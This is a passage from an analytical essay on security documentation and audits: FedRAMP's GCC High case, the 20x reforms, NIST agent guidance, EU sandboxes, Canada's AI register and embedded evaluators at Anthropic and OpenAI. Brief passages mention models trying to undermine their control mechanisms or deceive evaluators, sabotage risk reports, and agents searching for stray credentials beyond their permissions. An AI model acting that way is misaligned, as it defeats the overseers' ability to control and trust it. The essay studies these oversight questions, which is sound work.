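The best-documented case, which went badly, is GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 after an assessor's review, and it reached FedRAMP's own reviewers that April. They wanted diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. Former reviewers told Dudley and Burke that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where along the route the data was encrypted.

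FedRAMP ended its review of GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, still without the diagrams. A new team restarted the review in 2024, got through only two of the product's many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized the product on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report on its deficiencies, because refusing would have affected agencies that already used it.

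Microsoft's liaison, John Bergin, blamed the lack of a standard for drawing such diagrams. This isn't the whole explanation, because FedRAMP had sent a template. But the two sides evidently never agreed on how much detail was enough. Microsoft has since defended the authorization as the result of a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review".

The assessors' formal results may also have been incomplete. FedRAMP had encouraged assessment firms to tell it privately about any criticism they didn't want their paying client to see. A former reviewer says that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft had hired, both admitted privately that they could hardly get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it knew of no private channel. If the reviewer is right, an agency that read only the official assessment missed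 the assessors' main reservation.

Microsoft's written security plan for the Justice Department had a different gap, as it didn't mention foreign engineers. The department required a waiver for anyone who wasn't a US citizen to help maintain its systems, yet Microsoft used engineers based in China to service GCC High. Microsoft concedes the omission but says it had told officials about the foreign engineers before 2020. Even if it had, anyone who joined the department later and relied on the plan wouldn't have known.

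A plan that Microsoft gave the Defense Department in 2025 came closer to disclosing the practice. According to ProPublica, the plan said that screened operators escort any unscreened staff who need access, but not that the unscreened staff included foreigners working abroad. The sentence about escorts could be accurate and still not tell an official the staff's citizenship. ProPublica also reported that the department later required logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, with their country of origin and the commands they ran. A plan for the refund agent could have the same defect if it said that "an authorized reviewer" approves refunds above $100 but not that the reviewer is another AI model.

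There are signs of a wider problem with security plans, though one disputed product can't show how often they are wrong. Dudley and Burke report that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes, found some agencies' reviews lacking in quality. In 1990, long before cloud computing, NIST reviewed agencies' plans and couldn't tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement".

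The record on delay is mixed. GCC High took more than four and a half years, but FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in the 2025 fiscal year and cleared its backlog. Costs are harder to establish. FedRAMP opened a consultation on reporting assessment costs only in January 2026, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026).

Greater speed may also have led to less checking. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. Agencies often lack the staff to make that judgement, so they rely heavily on what the provider and the assessor it pays have written.

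### From security plans to decision records

FedRAMP now largely agrees with the criticism of its paperwork. In a January 2026 proposal, it described security plans as text that one person writes by hand and another reviews by hand, and that is "not directly tied to the system itself". OSCAL, a machine-readable format for these plans, hadn't changed this. In 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorizations under Rev5, its older process, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. The proposal attributes this partly to a chicken-and-egg problem in which agencies had no machine-readable plans to work with and providers had little reason to produce them.

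The proposal would have made OSCAL or another approved machine-readable format compulsory from 30 September 2026. After public comments, FedRAMP softened the proposal in March, deciding to retire Word and Excel files but accept most of the material as lightly structured text. New rules took effect on 4 July, and FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* describes simplified JSON documents, with OSCAL as an option in some cases. *OSCAL Cliff Notes for Business and Technical Leaders*, which the consultancy Pivot Point Security last updated in March, still calls OSCAL essential for federal authorizations, but this is out of date for FedRAMP.

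The July rules also abolish the system security plan. A certification package overview with a "security decision record" replaces it, because FedRAMP wants to know what a provider has done and considers its plans "not particularly relevant". The rules also replace the list of open fixes, which providers had mostly used as a way to tolerate weaknesses for long periods, with a list of accepted weaknesses.

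FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires both verification and validation of each rule's implementation. Verification establishes that the measure is appropriate for the rule, and validation establishes that it is in place and works. The provider does both, and the independent assessor repeats them. Both checks are useful for the refund agent. If the tool refuses a $501 refund, the $500 limit passes validation. It would probably fail verification, because the museum's policy lets the agent refund only $100 without a supervisor. A form with a single box for "limit tested" could not record both results.

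A JSON file can contain the same unchecked paragraph as a Word file, so changing the format doesn't by itself make a record more accurate. FedRAMP therefore encourages providers to replace prose with data taken directly from the running system. Under its January proposal, nothing written by generative AI would count as such data. An export of the refund agent's token scopes would qualify, but the agent's summary of its own permissions wouldn't.

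FedRAMP 20x, which will replace the Rev5 process, goes furthest in this direction. It judges services by "Key Security Indicators", which providers support with measurements. At Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, the record must include up to a year of daily figures where they exist. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, and existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

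So far there is little evidence about whether 20x records are more accurate. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reports that the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification around the start of November. By then seven products had the entry-level Class A, and nearly 100 more had begun the process. Automation hasn't removed the need for human reviewers. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that FedRAMP reviewed only 13 of the first pilot's 26 complete packages during that phase, which it attributes to unexpected demand and a government shutdown.

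### NIST's unfinished guidance for agents

None of these documents yet includes a federal standard for applying AC-6 to AI agents. NIST plans to supply one through control overlays, which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls and guidance that adapt a standard baseline. In OSCAL, an overlay would be a profile, which could keep the identifier "ac-6" and add, for example, a requirement that an agent's limits apply across repeated calls.

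NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* uses the term "Super Intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order tells agencies to write it instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, but as of October it had published only an annotated outline for predictive AI.

A separate NIST project covers agents' identities and authorization. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of them but is still seeking help in deciding the project's scope and whether a demonstration is the best approach, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

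NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* gives the most specific advice so far. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. People often lend an agent their own login instead. If the refund agent signs in as the museum shop's manager, the payment company's log attributes every refund to the manager, and the assessor can't connect any of them to the agent's entry in the security plan. The post also recommends short-lived, narrow tokens and mentions Rich Authorization Requests, the standard that could have expressed PocketOS's purpose in its token. It warns that even a strictly limited agent may look for stray credentials, so an accurate entry for the agent's own token isn't enough if the agent can find others.

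### One boundary object or a family of documents?

The seven OSCAL documents are related, but they have different authors and no reader needs all of them equally. The parties share the requirement itself, AC-6, a sentence about necessary access. It fits Star and Griesemer's definition of a boundary object rather well, since the tool's maker turns it into a $500 check and the assessor turns it into a test with two $450 refunds. The documents around it resemble the museum's repositories and standardized forms, and identifiers link related entries.

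This arrangement has an advantage over a single shared file because the builder and the assessor can disagree openly about AC-6. The rules for the security decision record include a place for the provider to reply to the assessor's comments. If everyone had to approve one text, the doubt might be edited out.

People may follow the links without reading the linked documents. At a meeting about GCC High in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. Other agencies had treated the department's approval as a sign that the product met federal standards, although FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't establish that it did. The word "authorization" added to the problem. FedRAMP found that far too many people took it to mean that the whole government had accepted a product's risks, when each agency has to decide for itself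 whether to accept them. FedRAMP now calls its own decision "certification".

### An agent whose tools change every week

FedRAMP's timetable suits cloud services better than agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that providers must submit quarterly reports and give notice of significant changes. If the refund agent's tools change weekly, a quarter covers about 13 versions. The January proposal would have let a provider that completed a significant change on 12 February wait until 31 March to update its package. The agent could have changed six more times by then. It is also unclear which changes would count as significant. A new gift-card tool probably would, but a higher limit in the existing refund tool might not, even though it could cost the museum more.

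The identifiers would need to be more specific. "ac-6" can stay the same for years, but "refund-tool-07" has to refer to one exact version of the tool's code and description. The same goes for the prompt and the token. Otherwise, the assessor's result from Monday could appear to cover a tool that the builder installed on Friday. The decision record's required metadata already includes a version, the time of the last update and its source, but these apply to the record, and the agent can change while the record stays the same.

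One way to prevent that is to make access depend on the record. The builder's software could withhold credentials from a new version of a tool until that version has an entry in the record and has passed the $501 and double-refund tests on a test account. The assessor would then check the tests and the software that enforces this rule instead of approving every version. The builder would have to keep the record up to date, much as the carmakers did with their prescriptive models. The rule would slow some updates and miss any harmful combination of tools that nobody had thought to test.

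People would still have to write some of the record, such as the reason for the $500 limit and whether the museum ever agreed to it. They would also have to read it, and agencies already struggle with records that change far less often. If the museum received a notice for every new version, its staff would soon tire of them, as people do of approval prompts. It would be more useful to notify the museum only when a change lets the agent reach new data or spend more money, or gives the museum a new duty such as replacing the token.

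## Regulatory sandboxes, public registers and outside assessors

Assessors of US government cloud services start from a catalog of numbered controls. Nobody has finished an equivalent for AI agents, so regulators and outside assessors have to work out what a good record contains while already relying on one. Charlotte Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, argues that boundary object theory handles situations like this badly because it assumes agreed standards.

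### Working without standards

Two of Star and Griesemer's four types of boundary object, repositories and standardized forms, need a standard by definition. Lee says maps and borders arguably need one too, since people have to agree on how to measure and draw them. Grinnell and Alexander had the authority to set the rules at Berkeley, but Lee wanted to know how people manage when nobody has set any.

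Between December 2001 and March 2003, she spent over 200 hours with a team at a large natural history museum designing a travelling exhibition about dogs. The educators, exhibit designers, builder and off-site curators weren't used to working together. They shared plenty of documents but disagreed about what they were for. The curators wrote a long narrative with a chapter for each topic and believed it was the plan for the exhibition. The educators used it as raw material and soon replaced it with a shorter narrative of their own. One curator was stunned to find the staff removing whole concepts, and the curators fought this for the rest of the project.

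Lee calls such documents boundary negotiating artifacts. People use them to work out who does what and how to record it, and sometimes to win that argument. She describes five kinds:

- Self-explanation artifacts are private aids, such as the table in which one educator organised the material for her labels.
- Inclusion artifacts propose something new. A designer sketched a theatre about dogs in myth, and the overworked educators discouraged him from showing it to the curators, who would insist on building it. He showed it to them, and they did.
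- Compilation artifacts gather information for another group. A designer named Angela made a table that matched images to labels for the graphic designers.
- Structuring artifacts set the order of the work, as the two rival narratives did.
- Borrowed artifacts serve a purpose their makers never intended. The man who scheduled the building work couldn't get specifications, so he cut up his colleagues' documents and pasted together a sheet for each exhibit.

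Angela's table came close to being a boundary object. Lee decided it wasn't one because Angela invented the field names as she went along and had to explain to the graphic designers how to read it.

The shop and its agent builder would probably draw up a first list of limits that resembles Angela's table. They would invent the columns as they went along and have to explain them to anyone who joined later, such as an auditor. The shop's handbook and the refund tool's settings are more like the rival narratives, since each sets a different limit and whoever wrote it expects the agent to follow it.

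Lee's evidence comes from one team with a common goal. Her criticism applies less to Star and Griesemer, who had named standardized methods as the other main reason for the museum's success, than to later researchers who forgot about those methods. She also leaves open whether negotiation is a stage that groups pass through on the way to standards or a lasting alternative for short or unusual projects. If the shop's tools change every week, its record may never settle into anything like Grinnell's rules.

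### Regulatory sandboxes

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulatory sandbox is a controlled environment in which a national authority supervises and advises a firm developing an AI system. Every member state must set up at least one. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that Lee's kind of negotiation happens in these sandboxes.

Their example is a small firm that develops software to rate job applicants. The Act requires human oversight of such software, but the technical standards that would define this oversight aren't in place. In the sandbox, the firm proposes a design and a way to test it, and the authority responds. After several rounds, they may settle what counts as enough oversight for this product. The AI system and the legal requirement are the boundary objects. The test plans, the dashboards and the parties' final report are the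 artifacts through which they negotiate what the requirement means.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues conclude that some legal uncertainty is useful, because a rule that settles the question too early would prevent this learning. That is plausible for agents. "Human oversight" of refunds could mean a person approving each payment or checking the logs weekly, and fixing one answer before anyone has compared them would be rash. But a bad guess harms the job applicants, while the firm and the authority learn from it. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues consider uncertainty useful only "within reasonable bounds", which they don't specify.

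The paper also compares two proposed technical designs for sandboxes and identifies what such a tool needs: a machine-readable core, different views for different readers, and reusable results. In one design, each party writes its requirements in a common formal language. If the text stopped changing between rounds, that could show that the parties had settled on a meaning, but it could also show that nobody was maintaining the text, as happened with the carmakers' architecture models. The paper's analysis is based on published proposals, not on observation of a working sandbox.

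Several of the same researchers then built a tool of this kind, described in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026). A user first fills in a form about the AI system's purpose, users and data. The tool helps them match legal requirements to tests and checklists from a catalogue. It then runs the tests and shows the results on a dashboard where the firm, technical experts and the regulator can comment. It also generates a report and keeps tamper-proof logs of each round of testing.

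The researchers tested it by showing it to people at events:

| Version | Audience | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only | 10 people at a technology conference | Only technical people really understood it |
| First prototype | 40 at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop for authorities and EU initiatives | It was still too technical, and some firms would need checklists instead of tests |
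| Improved prototype | 30 in a conference session and 40 in individual discussions | Technical and non-technical people both liked it |

Early feedback that regulators couldn't follow the design was valuable and led the team to change it. But regulators who like a demonstration may still not understand a real test result. Such results are hard to interpret because, as Landa-Oregi and colleagues point out, 99% accuracy may be fine for a security camera with an alert system but unacceptable for a car that has to detect pedestrians. They didn't measure whether regulators using the tool would notice the difference. They present the tool as a design proposal, and nobody has yet used it in a live sandbox. Confidentiality agreements also prevent them from publishing what participants said, so outsiders can't check how the team interpreted the feedback.

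The tool is also unlikely to be a boundary negotiating artifact in Lee's sense. The exhibition team she studied made its own sketches and tables while its members were still disagreeing. A catalogue of ready-made tests is more like the Berkeley museum's standardized forms, and whoever chooses the tests has already settled part of what the parties were supposed to negotiate.

### Who chooses the fields

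Isto Huvila (2011), in *The politics of boundary objects*, studied this kind of influence in archaeological reports, which field archaeologists, heritage managers and land developers all rely on although their interests conflict. Huvila argues that bridging such groups isn't necessarily neutral. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, which continues the university guide to the concept, quotes his strongest claim, that making or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention". This means that the maker tries to get everyone else to work with the maker's view. For example, if an archaeologist leaves a wall out of a report, the land developer never hears of it, so the archaeologist doesn't have to argue that it is unimportant.

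The guide also notes that Bowker and Star limit the concept to cases where the parties are relatively equal, so the weights and measures that colonial governments imposed don't count as boundary objects. By that standard, the access token in the PocketOS case probably wasn't one either, since Railway alone decided which kinds of token existed.

Canada's public register of government AI, released in November 2025, is a good test of Huvila's argument because the government that uses the systems also designed the record. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. A reader can't tell from the register alone whether the others use no AI or haven't reported it.

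Each entry has fields for matters such as the system's purpose, main users, developer, data sources and expected results. Das and colleagues found these gaps:

- 24.4% of the entries, about 100 systems, don't specify their data practices. Others give only "internal documents" or "data from SharePoint".
- Entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes, even for medical decisions and security screening.
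- Many entries mention no uncertainty or possible error, although the systems classify or summarise things and will sometimes get them wrong.
- Entries that mention new procedures often don't explain who checks the output or takes over a difficult case.

The government uses 86% of the systems internally, mostly to work more efficiently, so the entries describe them as tools that save time. The entries give little help to someone whose case a system has flagged and who wants to know what an official can do about a mistaken flag.

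This supports a modest version of Huvila's argument, that whoever chooses the fields largely determines which questions a reader can answer, even if every entry is true. The stronger claim, that the maker is always trying to impose a view, goes beyond this evidence. Das and colleagues read the entries but didn't study how officials designed the form or filled it in, so some gaps may come from haste. Some of the missing information may be elsewhere, since a 2019 directive requires a separate impact assessment for automated decision systems. They also read the entries using a framework that emphasises human discretion and training, which makes gaps in those areas easier to find.

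The same thing could happen to a shared permission record. If the payment company designs the form, it will probably have a field for a token's scope but none for whether the goods were damaged, and the opposite is likely if the shop designs it. An auditor would want a say in which fields the form has before anyone fills it in.

### Different documents for different readers in the EU

For systems it classes as high-risk, the AI Act gives separate duties to the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. These duties produce more than one record, and different people read them. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that sorts job applications would be, so suppose the shop buys one.

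| Document or duty | Who is responsible | Who uses it | What it might contain for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developer | Authorities, and an outside certifier where the Act requires one | The design, the test results and the code that stops the agent from sending rejections itself |
| Instructions for use | Developer | The shop | The agent's purpose and known limits, and a rule that a recruiter must confirm each rejection |
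| Logs | The system records events, and the developer and the shop each keep the logs they control for at least six months | Anyone monitoring or investigating the agent | Which applications the agent opened and what it recommended |
| Deployer's duties | The shop | Its own staff and, after a serious incident, the developer and authorities | A competent recruiter supervises the agent and follows the instructions |

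This division lets a recruiter follow short instructions without reading an engineering file, but it makes checking one document against the other difficult. The Act gives the shop no general right to see the technical documentation, so the shop can't easily find out whether the code blocks rejections. An outsider may not check the agent before the shop starts using it, either. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues use recruitment software as their example of a system whose developer may assess its own compliance. Where the Act requires an outside certifier, they describe the assessment as an audit of the technical documentation.

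The agent's effective authority can also be missing from all of the documents. The developer has to describe how the system interacts with other software, but it writes that description before the shop connects the agent to its email account and staff database. If the shop supplies a token that opens every employee's file, the developer's documents can describe the product correctly and still omit that access.

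These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally applied them to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amends the timetable. Parliament and the Council negotiated a delay until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues note that the Omnibus also changes the provisions on sandboxes, so firms are trying to interpret requirements while the law is still changing.

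### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have recently given outsiders access to more than their documents. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". This arrangement is broader than METR's investigation of the cybersecurity tests. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce and METR.

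The agreements differ mainly in how much an assessor can look at.

| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff | Six people from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
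| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Openness about limits | In its October assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

An outside assessment can be useful even if its scope is narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will look for attempts by models to undermine the mechanisms that control them, during training, testing and use inside the company. But an assessor with a fixed scope can't follow a problem into another department, as an employee might be able to.

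OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but also says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

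So far all of this is voluntary, although an Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### What redaction removes

A developer can redact parts of a risk report without greatly limiting the public's understanding of the risk. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including its five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels but concluded that disclosing the passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

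The same right had a much larger effect in the autumn, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

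How much a redaction clause removes depends on the report's subject as well as the clause's wording. A rule that covers only sensitive information removes little from a report about safeguards but a great deal from one about how fast the company is advancing, because the evidence in that report is itself sensitive. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

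A public document can also be accurate but less informative than the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both versions are consistent with 1.97, but someone who read only the public one might have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

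### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In an earlier post on external testing, OpenAI says that outside assessments protect a company against "self-confirmation". OpenAI also describes confidentiality terms as part of how it structures such work.

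The argument about malicious actors is even stronger for permission records than for most safety reports. An honest record of the shop's refund agent would state that the tool rejects single refunds above $500 but does not check the total of separate refunds. An auditor needs this information, but a thief could use it to split a large refund into smaller ones. The shop should fix the fault, but until it does, publishing the full record would increase its losses. The commercial argument is weaker here, because a list of what an agent can access may reveal a firm's suppliers and spending limits but seldom how anyone built the model.

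An auditor who has agreed to keep the details confidential should still see them, so the public and the auditor may need different versions of one record, as in the sandbox designs with separate views for separate readers. To keep the public version from misleading readers, the auditor could adapt METR's practice and state there, for every entry the shop withholds, that it has seen the entry and whether its conclusion depends on it. The auditor should write these statements because the shop has an interest in making the omissions look minor.

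### An auditor who has only the record

If the shop instead gives its auditor only the permission record, the auditor can still ask why the limits in it differ. A later investigator can also hold the shop to any precise, dated claim in the record.

An outsider can also use a document to see that its argument is incomplete. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued the danger from models automating research was very low. METR, which had also received non-public material, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Someone with only the report could have made the same criticism, but would have had less reason to agree with the conclusion.

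The auditor can't establish the agent's effective authority, and more documentation from the shop wouldn't help much if the shop has never tested that authority. Claims about oversight are just as hard to check from a distance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. If nobody connected the shop's monitor to a second support inbox, an auditor couldn't learn that from a record that reads "a monitor reviews all refunds".

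Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about monitors holds regardless. Access isn't sufficient either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Six skilled METR employees with company laptops could still miss a fault that a simple test would find.

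A shop can't host six assessors for months, but its auditor could get most of what matters from a read-only view of the token settings, a test account for attempting refunds, and logs sent directly from the payment company so that the shop can't edit them. The auditor can then use the permission record as a list of claims to check. Without this access, an honest auditor can report only that the shop made the claims and whether they contradict one another.
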